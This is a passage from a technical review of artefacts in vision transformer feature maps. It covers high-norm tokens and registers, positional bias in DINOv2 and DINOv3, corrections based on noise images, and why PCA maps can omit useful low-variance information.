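| Aircraft model, accuracy (%) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Car model, accuracy (%) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| ImageNet category, accuracy (%) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |

A high-norm token in a patch of sky identifies the aircraft in the picture nearly as well as the [CLS] token does, even though the patch itself contains almost no information about which aircraft it is. Darcet and colleagues infer that large models learn to recognise redundant patches, discard their local content and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

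### Registers as a test and a remedy

If high-norm patches appear because the model lacks working space, adding spare tokens should prevent them. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* tested this by training DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III with these tokens, called registers. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared in all three models, and in DINOv2 the registers had high norms instead. One register was enough to remove the visible spots.

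The information stored in high-norm tokens also moved to the registers. In a DINOv2 model without registers, high-norm tokens gave an aircraft accuracy of 73.3%; in a model with one register, that register gave 71.1%. The position accuracy of ordinary patches hardly changed, at 66.3% without registers and 65.8% with four, so registers remove bad patches from the map without making the good ones more local.

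Registers greatly improved DINOv2's poor results with LOST, and four of them add less than 2% to the computation. But the model has to be trained with registers from the start, so getting a clean map from an existing backbone this way would mean retraining it, which takes a lot of compute.

### How a few neurons produce the outliers

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* identifies the part of the network that lengthens the tokens. The MLP in each layer consists of many neurons. For a given token, neuron n has an activation aₙ, and it adds that multiple of a fixed vector wₙ to the token:

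t″ = t′ + Σₙ aₙwₙ,

apart from a constant offset. A neuron with a very large activation can therefore lengthen a token by itself, always in the same direction.

In OpenCLIP Base, the maximum token norm jumped after the MLP of layer 6, and the [CLS] token began to concentrate its attention on single patches immediately afterwards. Fewer than 10 neurons in that layer had consistently large activations on the patch with the highest norm. In DINOv2 Large, the jump came at layer 17, with fewer than 25 such neurons. These "register neurons" were active at all the outlier positions in an image and almost nowhere else. The OpenCLIP register neurons that were examined also had vectors wₙ with unusually large entries in the same few channels, which fits the shared extra vector in the calculation above.

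To test whether the register neurons cause the outliers, the team edited their activations. For each register neuron, they copied its highest activation to a patch of their choice and set it to zero everywhere else. The high-norm token then appeared at the chosen patch, and the attention moved there too. They could even arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart. The same edit to random neurons had no such effect, even when the team gave them the register neurons' large activations.

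The team also used the edit to erase text. Writing another object's name on an object can make CLIP misclassify it, and did so in 50.5% of the test images. After the team moved the outliers onto the patches with writing, the misclassification rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the writing in the image itself (7.6%). This is good evidence that a token loses its local content when it becomes an outlier.

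To clean the maps, the team added one token filled with zeros and moved the outliers into it. This "test-time register" needs no training. It removed the excess norm from the patch tokens in both OpenCLIP and DINOv2, and it made DINOv2's attention maps look similar to those of a model trained with registers.

### Storage or a constant push

One result in the same work complicates the storage explanation. Setting the register neurons to zero, without moving the outliers elsewhere, cut OpenCLIP's accuracy at matching ImageNet photographs to category names from 71.3% to 55.6%. The network relies on the outliers, but a fixed substitute restored accuracy to 71.3%. This substitute, which the researchers call an attention bias, gives every attention head one extra key and value, each the average of the test-time register's keys or values over 1,000 images.

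A key and value that are the same for every image cannot carry information about a particular image. In this model and on this task, the output therefore seems to depend on the outliers' constant effect on attention rather than on any summary of the scene stored in them. One possible reason is that a token's attention weights must sum to one, so when a head has nothing useful to collect, its weight must still go somewhere harmless.

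This is consistent with the probes, which show that high-norm tokens contain information about the whole image, even if later layers make little use of it. But it weakens the inference that the model keeps these tokens as memory because they contain global information. The attention-bias experiment covers only OpenCLIP Base, so DINOv2 may use its outliers differently.

### Do the findings hold for other architectures?

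Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the probes on released models, including Swin and PVT, two hierarchical transformers that shrink the token grid in stages. They defined outliers as the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model. The classification columns show the ImageNet accuracy of a classifier that receives a single token.

| Model | Position, ordinary (%) | Position, longest 2% (%) | Category, ordinary (%) | Category, longest 2% (%) |
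|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Giant | 45.5 | 7.6 | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| DINOv2 Small | 28.1 | 19.2 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| OpenCLIP Base | 6.8 | 8.2 | 59.2 | 69.5 |
| DeiT-III Medium | 7.5 | 7.1 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| Swin Small | 19.4 | 13.4 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| PVT b2 | 37.8 | 100.0 | 69.3 | 63.5 |

The DINOv2 Giant result confirms the original finding, with a larger gap on both tests. The OpenCLIP and DeiT-III results also support it on global information but are less clear on position. OpenCLIP's high-norm tokens give the exact position slightly more often than its normal tokens, but their average error is much larger.

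The reassessment also states that tokens with higher norms contain more positional information. This holds only for PVT, where accuracy rose steadily as the team restricted the test to tokens with higher norms. The team attributes PVT's strong positional information to its convolutions, which tie each token to its place in the image. That explains why PVT's tokens encode position well in general, but not why the highest-norm tokens do so perfectly. PVT's final grid has only 7 × 7 cells, so the top 2% of tokens by norm amount to about one per image. If that token is nearly always in the same cell, a probe can predict the cell without using any richer positional code. Counting how often the highest-norm token falls in each cell would show whether this is the case.

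Another disagreement may come from the choice of layer. Baxevanakis and colleagues found bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2 Large at patches whose output tokens had ordinary norms, and concluded that attention artefacts and high-norm tokens are distinct. But the last layer computes its attention from its input tokens, and in this model the norms of the outliers shrink in that layer. A bright spot without a high-norm output token may therefore still have a high-norm input token. Their plots of the last layer partly fit this explanation, since some tokens in DINOv2 Large have high-norm keys but low-norm queries and values, so they could receive a lot of attention while contributing little to the layer's output. The pattern isn't general, however, because in OpenCLIP Base all three vectors have low norms.

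*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) proposes that high-norm patch tokens carry texture and background instead of global information. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few learned patterns, on tokens from layer 8 of DINOv2 Small. A vision-language model then described the image patches where each pattern was strongest. Patterns from the high-norm patch tokens mostly matched texture and background, while those from registers matched objects and other high-level concepts.

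This is weak evidence against the storage explanation. The team selected the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms, but Darcet and colleagues found no separate group of outliers in the Small model, so these may just be the highest-norm ordinary tokens. The descriptions also come from the pixels under each token, so a token in the sky would be labelled "sky" even if its vector encoded the aircraft.

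### Is the norm the real fault?

Shi and colleagues define an artefact as a background patch whose token, whatever its length, closely resembles the [CLS] token and so scores as if it showed the main subject. They measure these artefacts with Point-in-Box, the percentage of single-object photographs in which the patch most similar to the [CLS] token lies inside the object's bounding box.

| Model | High-norm tokens | Point-in-Box (%) |
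|---|---|---|
| ViT trained on labels | yes | 42.7 |
| The same with registers | no | 41.5 |
| OpenCLIP | yes | 39.8 |
| The same with registers | no | 37.6 |
| DINO | no | 45.3 |

Registers remove the high-norm tokens but slightly lower this score. DINO never had high-norm tokens, yet its best match still falls outside the object in more than half of the images. Shi and colleagues conclude that high norms are a late symptom of object information spreading into background tokens. They call this spread lazy aggregation and attribute it partly to a training signal that describes only the whole image.

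Two experiments support part of this account. Limiting attention to small windows in every layer of a Small model raised Point-in-Box from 50.1% to 59.8%. Using larger patches, which leaves fewer background tokens, raised it from 44% to 52% in a Base model. Both changes also lowered classification accuracy by seven or eight points, so they affected more than the background tokens. The comparison with convolutional networks, which score between 54% and 71%, is harder to interpret because their global vector is the average of the local ones, whereas a ViT's [CLS] token is a separate vector. The similarity therefore measures something slightly different in the two cases.

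Most of the conflict with Darcet and colleagues disappears when token length and Point-in-Box are treated as separate measures. Registers remove long patch tokens, as Darcet and colleagues claim and Shi and colleagues confirm, but they do not stop global information from spreading into tokens of ordinary length. The two faults also appear at different times. Point-in-Box was low from the start of training in a label-supervised model, while DINOv2's long tokens appeared only after a third of the run. Whether both faults have the same cause remains in dispute. When Shi and colleagues built the [CLS] token only from selected patches, Point-in-Box rose by 12 points and the long tokens vanished. That fits a common cause, but the new design could also have removed each fault separately.

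Other studies also suggest that normal token norms don't guarantee good patch features. Siméoni and colleagues saw the similarity noise in DINOv3 despite registers and stable token norms. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, trained DINOv2-style models with a learned attention bias, which suppresses high-norm tokens without registers. Giving the [CLS] and patch tokens separate normalisation weights still improved the patch features. A norm histogram without outliers therefore rules out high-norm tokens but doesn't show that each token describes its own patch.

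### What to do when a map shows such patches

The norm map comes first. If the odd patches have ordinary lengths in every layer, the remedies below are aimed at the wrong problem.

Masking is the simplest remedy for a single figure. The researcher picks a cutoff in the histogram's gap, leaves the high-norm tokens out of the PCA or clustering, and draws them in grey. For an attention map, the remaining weights can be rescaled to sum to one. Masking leaves a few holes, about six in the example photograph and mostly in plain areas. Filling them with the average of their neighbours looks better but shows values the model did not produce. Masking loses little else, since ordinary patches were about equally informative with and without registers.

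Clipping the colour range is even easier and keeps every patch, but it only changes the display. Scaling all vectors to length one is also limited, because it leaves their directions unchanged. In the calculation above, the extra vector makes up 98% of an outlier's length even after scaling, so the token still points in the wrong direction.

For a new project, a backbone trained with registers is usually the better choice. DINOv2 is available with registers in four sizes, and the registers add little computation. However, these models are trained separately from the originals, so a clean map from one doesn't explain why an existing system with a different backbone made a mistake.

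Test-time registers leave the original weights unchanged. The user needs access to the activations inside the network, a set of images for finding the register neurons, and a suitable cutoff and number of neurons for each model. Once this is set up, the model processes one extra token per image. In LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP, the outliers caused false spots in the language model's attention to the picture, and a test-time register removed those spots. A fixed attention bias can replace the extra token, but the evidence for this comes from a single model.

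The edit slightly changes the computation, so the caption should state that the map comes from the edited network. Anyone studying how the released model behaves should also show the unedited map next to it.

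## Position and other structure the model adds to the maps

High-norm tokens disturb a few patches, but a model can also add structure across the whole map. This structure may look like a smooth change of colour or a compact region, even when nothing in the photograph matches it. Much of it reflects each patch's position in the frame. Some of it comes from PCA itself, which produces gradients and waves from any data that varies smoothly.

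### Gradients from smoothness alone

Suppose a row has 16 patches, each with a 768-channel vector. The first vector is random, and each later one is its left neighbour's vector plus a small random step. Neighbouring patches are therefore similar and distant ones are not, but the row contains no objects and no record of position.

For a row of N such patches, the scores on component k come close to a cosine wave,

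zᵢₖ ∝ cos(πk(i − ½)/N),

and the component's variance is proportional to 1/sin²(πk/2N). The first component changes steadily from one end of the row to the other, the second separates both ends from the middle, and the third completes one and a half waves. With 16 patches, these components carry about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. A PCA map of random steps would therefore show clean colour bands and an explained variance of 84%.

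On a square grid, features that vary equally smoothly in both directions produce a left-to-right gradient and a top-to-bottom gradient with equal variance. PCA can then return any mixture of the two, such as a pair of diagonal gradients.

Features of real photographs vary smoothly for several reasons, such as gradual changes in light across the scene and attention mixing information between patches. A gradient in one map is therefore weak evidence that the features encode position. A better test is whether the same direction in feature space gives the same gradient in other images, as it would with a positional code. A second row of random steps would have the same cosine shapes but along different directions, so components saved from the first row would show no consistent gradient in it.

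### Predicting where a patch was

Pawlowsky and colleagues measured positional bias with linear probes that predict a patch's horizontal and vertical coordinates together. They used the 100 microscope images described at the start, 100 photographs of textures and 100 images of white noise. An R² of 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average position, and a negative R² means it does worse.

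| Model | Training | Position encoding | Microscope images | Textures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, Small+ | self-distilled | rotary | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2, Small | self-distilled | learned | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| DINO, Base | self-distilled | learned | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| MAE, Base | masked pixels | learned | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| SAM encoder | masked pixels, then object masks | learned | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
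| ViT, Base | labels | learned | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| CLIP, Base | text | learned | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| EVA02, Base | supervised | rotary | 0.09 | −0.23 | −0.10 |

The type of position encoding doesn't determine the bias. DINOv3 and EVA02 both use rotary encoding, but one has the highest score on microscope images and the other has one of the lowest. Training seems to matter more, although we can't tell from the table which part of it is responsible. SAM scores high even though its training was supervised. This may be because it was first trained as a masked autoencoder, or because it learned to segment, a task that needs a separate prediction for each location.

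Smooth features alone could also help a probe, because the probe can interpolate between nearby training patches from the same image. The probes could not predict a ramp of random values, but this doesn't rule out the smoothness explanation, since a random ramp isn't smooth. Testing on whole regions that the probe had not seen is more informative, and it made little difference to the results. The strongest check applies a probe to a different image. A probe trained on one microscope image with DINOv2 features had an R² of 0.80 on other patches of that image, 0.59 on another microscope image and 0.49 on a texture photograph. Much of the positional signal therefore lies along the same directions in unrelated images.

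Some of the position information is in the ramp-like channels mentioned at the start, some of which are diagonal or radial. But setting the four most positional channels to zero lowered the R² on microscope images only from 0.86 to 0.84, so the remaining channels also contain enough information to recover position.

### Why rotary encoding does not prevent the bias

Rotary encoding makes the attention between two patches depend on the offset between them. Their features can still reflect their absolute positions, because a patch near an edge of the image has different neighbours from a patch in the middle.

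Suppose that in one attention head, each patch in a row of 16 identical patches attends equally to the [CLS] token and to every patch on its right. The leftmost patch has 15 patches to its right, so 1/16 of its attention goes to [CLS]. That share is 1/4 for a patch with three others to its right, and the rightmost patch attends only to [CLS]. Each patch takes up a different amount of the [CLS] token's content, so the head's output changes from left to right even though the patches are identical.

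Pawlowsky and colleagues tested which position encodings let a single attention layer learn to turn a fixed grid of random values into a map of coordinates. The layer succeeded with learned, sinusoidal and rotary encodings, but failed with ALiBi's distance penalty and with no encoding. They suggest that rotary encoding can represent position across the whole image because its slowest rotations change little from one patch to the next.

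DINOv2 adds its position embeddings once, at the input, and its individual channels become less positional towards the output, although a probe that reads all the channels predicts position about equally well at every layer. DINOv3 applies its rotation in every layer, and its channels become more positional with depth. A shallow layer is therefore not always more positional than a deep one, although it was in the PCA maps of the original DINO.

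In *AutoRASOR*, Zhang, Taha and colleagues (2026) used DINOv3 features from layer 5 because they found little positional bias there. Their system operates an electron microscope and picks places to magnify by looking for patches with very different feature vectors. Strong positional bias could make it pick opposite corners of the frame, whatever they showed. However, features from layer 5 may describe the content less well because they have passed through fewer layers.

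### Colours and clusters that follow the frame

A fixed positional signal stands out most when the content varies little. If position contributes a variance of 1 and the content of a street scene contributes 10, position accounts for 9% of the total variance. On a uniform material where content contributes only 0.5, the same signal accounts for 67%. This fits what Pawlowsky and colleagues saw in PCA maps, where the gradients were more prominent in satellite images than in photographs of dogs, and most prominent in micrographs.

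Preprocessing can hide the gradients. When the team gave every channel the same standard deviation before PCA, the gradients became fainter, because this scaling reduces the weight of high-variance positional channels. The features still contained positional information that a classifier or clustering method could use. The scaling recommended earlier for outlier dimensions can therefore make a biased backbone look unbiased, so it is worth drawing the map both with and without scaling.

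Clusters can follow position even after this scaling. The team standardised all 384 channels and ran k-means from 15 starting points. On a micrograph of an alloy whose structure repeats across the whole image, the DINOv2 clusters divided the frame by position instead of following the repeating structure. Someone unfamiliar with the material could mistake these regions for real differences in the sample. The team chose the examples to show this problem, and on ordinary photographs the clusters were generally good.

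### Replacing the position encoding

In the ALiBi version of DINOv2 that Pawlowsky and colleagues fine-tuned, the attention weights become

aᵢⱼ ∝ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d − m Dᵢⱼ),

where Dᵢⱼ is the distance between patches i and j, divided by the longest distance in the grid, and m is 1 for every head. The distances wrap around, so the right edge of the image borders the left edge and the top borders the bottom. Every patch then has the same set of distances to the others, and no patch is closer to an edge than any other.

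The original features used as the training target still had most of their positional bias. The fine-tuning worked anyway because the new network has no good way to represent a ramp across the frame, so it learned the rest of the target. Its positional R² on microscope images was −0.06. When a control with a fixed sinusoidal encoding got the same training, with the same four channels set to zero, the positional gradients came back, so the change of encoding was essential.

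On Pascal VOC 2012 photographs, a linear probe scored 76.2% mIoU for DINOv2, 76.9% with ALiBi and 75.7% for a version with no position encoding. ALiBi's gain was clearer when labels were scarce. In a second test, a classifier was trained on a few simulated scribbles on five micrographs of nickel alloys and tested on 17 others. After the first round of scribbles, it scored 0.57 mIoU with the ALiBi features and 0.29 with DINOv2's. The best scores after further rounds were 0.75 and 0.69, respectively. With only a few labelled spots, a classifier can easily use position, such as being near the left edge, as if it were a property of the material, and more labels correct this.

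ALiBi also has drawbacks. When the team enlarged a photograph of a dog from 518 to 1,246 pixels, the ALiBi model's features began to follow local colour and texture, while those of DINOv2 and DINOv3 still grouped the head as one part. The table of distances raised memory use from 240 to 765 megabytes for an image 1,500 pixels wide.

### False matches at equal coordinates

Positional bias also affects similarity maps between images. *INSID3* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026) compared marked points and objects in one photograph with every patch in another. With DINOv3, the map often showed high similarity at the same coordinates as the marked point or object, even when the second image showed something unrelated there. This happened mostly in plain background.

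Shared position can raise cosine similarity more in plain areas, where the content part of a patch's vector is shorter. Suppose the seed's vector has a content part of length 1 and a perpendicular positional part of length 0.5. A patch at the same place in the other image has the same positional part but unrelated content. If its content part also has length 1, its cosine similarity to the seed is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. If the patch shows empty sky and its content part has length 0.3, the similarity rises to 0.38.

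The team's remedy is the same projection that Mantha and colleagues used to remove background directions, but the directions come from noise instead. They run the backbone on an image of random noise, find the strongest directions in its features and remove them from the features of every real image. The noise image goes through the network only once, and each real image then needs one extra matrix multiplication.

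On SPair-71k, the point-matching benchmark, the share of matches within a tenth of the object's size changed as follows:

| Backbone | Original features (%) | After projection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, Small | 43.8 | 45.7 |
| DINOv3, Base | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| DINOv3, Large | 50.6 | 52.0 |
| DINOv2 | 50.5 | 50.8 |

DINOv3 gained between 0.9 and 6.6 points across stricter and looser tolerances, while DINOv2 hardly changed. The Base DINOv3 model initially scored well below DINOv2 but nearly matched it afterwards, so positional bias may explain most of that gap.

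The team removed 500 directions, about half of the 1,024 dimensions in the Large model, so some content could have gone with them. To check, they compressed the features with PCA before matching. The projected features matched 7.8 points better than the original ones with 32 components, but only 2.8 points better with many components. In the original features, position had evidently taken up some of the leading components, which are the ones a PCA map displays.

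Part of the gain may come from removing the offset shared by all patches, because this procedure, like that of Mantha and colleagues, doesn't centre the features first. In *Lens*, a search tool for satellite images, Akbari Asanjan, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity by subtracting the average of the real patches in a separate step. To remove position, they run DINOv3 on a constant image, subtract the average feature vector, and delete only 64 of 384 directions. They report that this positional projection accounts for most of the benefit. They also found that switching off the rotary encoding degraded the features, because the model had been trained with it. The deleted directions depend on the backbone and the input size, so changing either requires a new calibration run.

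Averaging over flipped or distorted views of the image is a simpler alternative. A ramp from 0 to 1 across an image averages to a constant 0.5 with its mirror image. But a flip doesn't change a pattern that depends on the distance from the centre, so averaging over flips leaves it in place. On a segmentation benchmark, Cuttano and colleagues scored 54.5% mIoU without correction, 56.5% after averaging 12 flipped or distorted views, and 57.6% with the noise projection. Adding more noise images and plain black, white or gradient images raised the last score by 0.1 points.

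The earlier paper *Denoising Vision Transformers* (2024), as Pawlowsky and colleagues describe it, found artefacts that depended little on an image's content and resembled the model's features for an empty, all-zero image. It suggested the position encoding as a possible cause. According to Mizrahi and colleagues, the method splits feature maps into a content part and shared positional parts by requiring different crops of an image to agree. A small trained network then removes the artefacts. In the test on microscope images, this network lowered DINOv2's positional R² only from 0.86 to 0.80. It reduced the left-to-right bias but strengthened the vertical one.

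### What white noise brings out

Position is only one kind of structure that a model can add. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for any spatial pattern in the features of a white-noise image, without specifying its shape beforehand. Each pixel in the image is independent of the others, so any smooth pattern across patches must come from the model. The title refers to pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces and other meaningful patterns in random shapes.

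They ran PCA on the final-layer keys and tested each component's map with Moran's I, which measures how much neighbouring cells resemble each other. For centred scores, it is the average product of neighbouring scores divided by the average squared score. The row (3, 1, −1, −3) gives (5/3)/5 = 0.33, the alternating row (1, −1, 1, −1) gives −1, and a map without spatial structure gives about 0. The components that passed the test looked like smooth waves in DINOv3, a mixture of gradients and grid patterns in DINOv2, and faint gradients in the original DINO.

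A second measure gives the share of the response that repeats from one noise image to the next. The team ran eight noise images, centred each set of features, averaged them in two groups of four and computed

κ = ⟨R̄₁, R̄₂⟩ / (mean of ‖Rᵢ‖²),

where R̄₁ and R̄₂ are the two group averages and Rᵢ is the response to image i. If a fixed pattern is twice as long as the part that changes with the noise, κ is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

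The consequences appeared in TokenCut, the graph method that draws a box around an object. The last two columns give the percentage of Pascal VOC 2007 images with a correct box:

| Backbone, Base size | κ | Original keys (%) | After scaling down the noise directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.20 | 68.7 | – |
| DINOv2 | 0.75 | 47.7 | 65.4 |
| DINOv3 | 0.96 | 42.5 | 68.1 |

When the team gave TokenCut 50 images of pure noise, it drew the same box on 46 of them with DINOv2 keys and on all 50 with DINOv3 keys. With DINO keys, the boxes varied. On real photographs, the newer models often produced a box that ran along two edges of the frame and covered at least 40% of the image. A large, tidy region can therefore come almost entirely from the model rather than from the image's content.

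The correction in the last column weakens directions instead of deleting them. It scales each noise direction so that its variance on the noise image equals the median variance of the remaining directions. If the variance is 100 and the median is 1, it multiplies the scores by 0.1. Lin and colleagues adjusted 62 of DINOv2's 768 directions, which carried 53% of the variance on photographs, and 13 of DINOv3's, which carried 65%. The model may not have added all of this variance, because content can vary along the same directions. Still, scaling the same number of random directions did not help.

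The size of the effect depends on the facet. With output vectors instead of keys, the correction raised DINOv2 from 42.1% to 52.1% and DINOv3 from 47.5% to 57.8%, but both models remained well below DINO's result with keys.

### Why position probes can miss the problem

A linear probe can recover a patch's coordinates as accurately from a weak signal as from a strong one, but similarity maps and clusters depend on how much variance the signal carries. Lin and colleagues therefore argue that decodable position is the wrong thing to measure. Their correction, which is invertible, greatly changed DINOv3's TokenCut results but left its linear segmentation score on ADE20K unchanged at 51.7% mIoU.

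The probe scores give this argument some support. The Base versions of DINO and DINOv2 have similar positional R² values on microscope images (0.71 and 0.76) but different κ values (0.20 and 0.75). However, κ is computed on noise, and the probe scores on noise also differ (0.52 and 0.89), so the probes do capture some of the difference. The two tests also use different facets.

RASA, a method that deletes only the directions that best predict coordinates, was also much less effective than Lin and colleagues' own correction. In their comparison, it raised TokenCut's score from 47.7% to 49.6% for DINOv2 and from 42.5% to 56.0% for DINOv3. Some of the added structure, such as DINOv2's grid patterns, does not fit a ramp well.

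Another experiment suggests that the shape of the pattern hardly matters. When the team added DINOv3's noise pattern to DINO's keys, TokenCut's score fell to about DINOv3's level. Shuffling the pattern across patches before adding it lowered the score just as much. The drop came from the share of variance the added signal took up, whether or not it formed a smooth map.

The noise pattern appears to come from patch-level losses. Among 24 self-supervised models, κ was between 0.08 and 0.24 for those trained only on whole-image losses and between 0.48 and 0.96 for those with a patch-level loss. Registers lowered κ in DINOv2, but only to about 0.5. The team also trained two Small models that differed only in whether they had iBOT's patch-level loss. The model with the loss developed the strong noise pattern within ten epochs and ended 5.6 points lower on object discovery, although it classified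 images better. Removing the loss from a trained iBOT model weakened the pattern. A model trained to predict hidden patches from their surroundings may learn strong priors about each patch, and noise contains no information to override them.

Cuttano and colleagues suspect instead that Gram anchoring, the added term that stabilises the similarities between patches, strengthened DINOv3's positional bias. Gram anchoring can't be necessary for the broader noise pattern, since iBOT and DINOv2 have that pattern without it. The smaller DINOv3 models they tested learned from the 7-billion-parameter model without using Gram anchoring themselves, so any effect would have to come through their teacher. Gram anchoring may still explain part of the difference between DINOv2 and DINOv3, but no experiment so far has isolated its effect.

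### Checking a map with blank, noise and flipped images

A few extra runs can show how much of a map comes from the model. These runs keep the trained weights and change only the input, unlike the control with an untrained network.

1. Run a constant grey image and two white-noise images with different random seeds, at the photograph's input size. Use the same layer, facet and normalisation.
2. Subtract each run's own average feature vector, then draw all the maps with the photograph's principal components and one colour scale.
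3. Mirror the photograph from left to right, run it again and flip the resulting map back. Fit one PCA to both versions so that their colours are comparable.
4. Repeat any similarity map or clustering on the noise images, with the seed at the same coordinates or with the same number of clusters.

The common colour scale matters most for the blank image, where it should keep tiny differences between patches faint. The ALiBi model showed clear bars on an all-zero input, although its wrapped distances should make every patch identical. Pawlowsky and colleagues suspect accumulated rounding errors, and adding small random changes to the distances made the bars disappear.

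| Check | Sign of structure from the model | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image | a pattern of similar strength to the photograph's | separate colour scaling |
| Two noise images | the same pattern in both | inputs unlike any photograph |
| Mirrored photograph | a gradient that reverses when the map is flipped back | patterns that are symmetric about the middle |
| Shifted crop | a boundary that stays with the frame | content that enters or leaves the crop |

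White noise is better than a constant grey image for measuring the directions to correct. With the grey image, nearly all the variation is smooth, and the Moran test accepted more than 250 directions in both DINOv2 and DINOv3. Using these directions still helped, but DINOv3's TokenCut score was 60.4%, compared with 68.1% for white noise.

Turning a photograph upside down is a poor test of how much a model relies on position. It lowered DINOv2's segmentation score from 76.2% to 47.6%, but it also lowered the score of a version without position encoding from 75.7% to 48.2%, so the drop must come mainly from the upside-down content. A left-to-right flip is a better test because it usually leaves a plausible scene. Shifting the image sideways and wrapping the cut-off strip around to the other side isolates position better still. DINOv2's score barely changed under this shift, at 76.0%, so its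 trained segmentation probe evidently uses little of the positional signal.

### When position is useful

A patch's position can help identify what it shows. Sky is usually at the top of a photograph, for example, and position is also informative in layered materials and fixed laboratory set-ups. Position also helps separate patches that look the same. In a photograph of a cat with a white shoulder against a white background, the DINOv2 version without position encoding failed to separate the shoulder from the background. The ALiBi version did better because it still used the distances between patches.

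Mizrahi and colleagues warn that removing all positional information severely weakens a model's ability to relate objects and points in an image. Cuttano and colleagues therefore use the projected features to match between images and the original features to group patches within an image. If a task needs absolute position, Pawlowsky and colleagues suggest adding the coordinates to the cleaned features as separate channels, so the user can control how heavily the coordinates are weighted.

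## What a clean map leaves out, and how well it predicts performance

A map free of odd patches and positional gradients can still omit information in the features. It can also look much better than another backbone's map even though the two backbones score about the same.

### A class that three colours cannot show

Suppose each patch of a tissue scan has four independent feature channels. The first three have variances of 100, 25 and 9. The fourth is 1 for healthy patches and −1 for diseased ones, in equal numbers, so its variance is 1. PCA returns the channels themselves as components, and the first three account for (100 + 25 + 9)/135 = 99.3% of the variance.

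Because the channels are independent, the map of these three components contains no information about the disease, and a classifier given only the three colour values could do no better than guessing. A linear probe on all four channels makes no errors, because the sign of the fourth channel is enough to identify the disease.

Similarity maps and clusters use the fourth channel, but it hardly affects them. The average squared distance between two patches is 2 × 134 = 268 if they belong to the same class and 272 if they don't, so k-means with two clusters would split the patches along the first channel. Drawing the fourth component alone in grey would show the disease perfectly, but with 768 components nobody knows in advance which one to draw. Standardising the channels wouldn't reliably help either, because all four would then have equal variance and PCA could return any mixture of them.

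### Why useful information can carry little variance

The example would matter little if the most useful information in a network also had the most variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this with small networks whose tasks they controlled. One network was trained to compute two properties of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each property had its own output, and the trained network computed both without error on new data, so they were equally important to the task.

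*Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), found that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the outputs, and the hard one only around 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, defined entirely by the easy property. Those two components were enough to identify the easy property perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until the analysis included at least four, so a map that shows the first three as colours would have missed it.

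The weak signal still controlled the network's answers. Shifting the features along the direction for the hard property changed the network's answer about that property but not about the easy one. The shift could be smaller than the one needed for the easy property.

Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. The network learns the easy property almost at once, and the variance devoted to it keeps growing long afterwards. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest of the imbalance comes from the number of ways to compute a complex property. For example, a network can check whether exactly one of two inputs is on by testing for "either, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate signals, which spread the variance over several patterns. Training on the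 hard property first and also counting all these patterns closed the gap.

Rare properties also accounted for less variance than common ones of the same difficulty. This may be partly arithmetic. If a property shifts the features by a fixed amount whenever it is present, the variance it contributes is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often it occurs. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a property present half of the time and 0.09 for one present 10% of the time. A small object part in a photograph has the same disadvantage because it covers few patches.

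Which properties will dominate a network's features is hard to predict. In synthetic images of single objects, colour, the easiest property to learn, explained the most variance in the features of plain convolutional networks. In ResNets, shape explained the most, although they learned it most slowly. When the image contained three objects and each question had only two possible answers, colour and texture explained more variance than shape in both designs. A map that mostly follows colour is therefore poor evidence that the network has failed to learn shape.

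The same imbalance can distort comparisons between backbones. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks by the similarities each assigned to pairs of inputs, much like comparing two Gram matrices. Two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple properties. Cosine distances gave similar results.

These experiments show that variance doesn't always reflect usefulness, but not how large the mismatch is in a backbone such as DINOv2. The networks were small, and variance was measured across inputs, not across the patches of one photograph. The bias also has exceptions. With the common Adam optimiser and a moderate amount of dropout, which switches off random units during training, the hard property ended up with slightly more variance.

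### Discarding components from satellite features

*Slum Detection and Density Mapping with AlphaEarth Foundations* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test on real dense features. AlphaEarth Foundations, a Google DeepMind model, provides a vector of 64 numbers per year for every 10-metre square of land. The team used these vectors to map slums in 12 cities. One set of models predicted whether each square contained any slum, and another estimated how much of it was slum. To see how many dimensions each task needed, the team retrained the models on only the vectors' leading principal components.

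The first 32 components carried 98.1% of the variance. With these alone, the classifiers kept 98% to 101% of their full score. The density models lost more:

| Density model | Share of full R² with 32 components (%) |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 86.6 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 85.8 |
| Random forest | 77.8 |

The discarded half of the components held 1.9% of the variance, yet removing it lowered the random forest's score by more than a fifth. Much of that loss came from the last eight components, since restoring them raised the forest's R² by 0.046.

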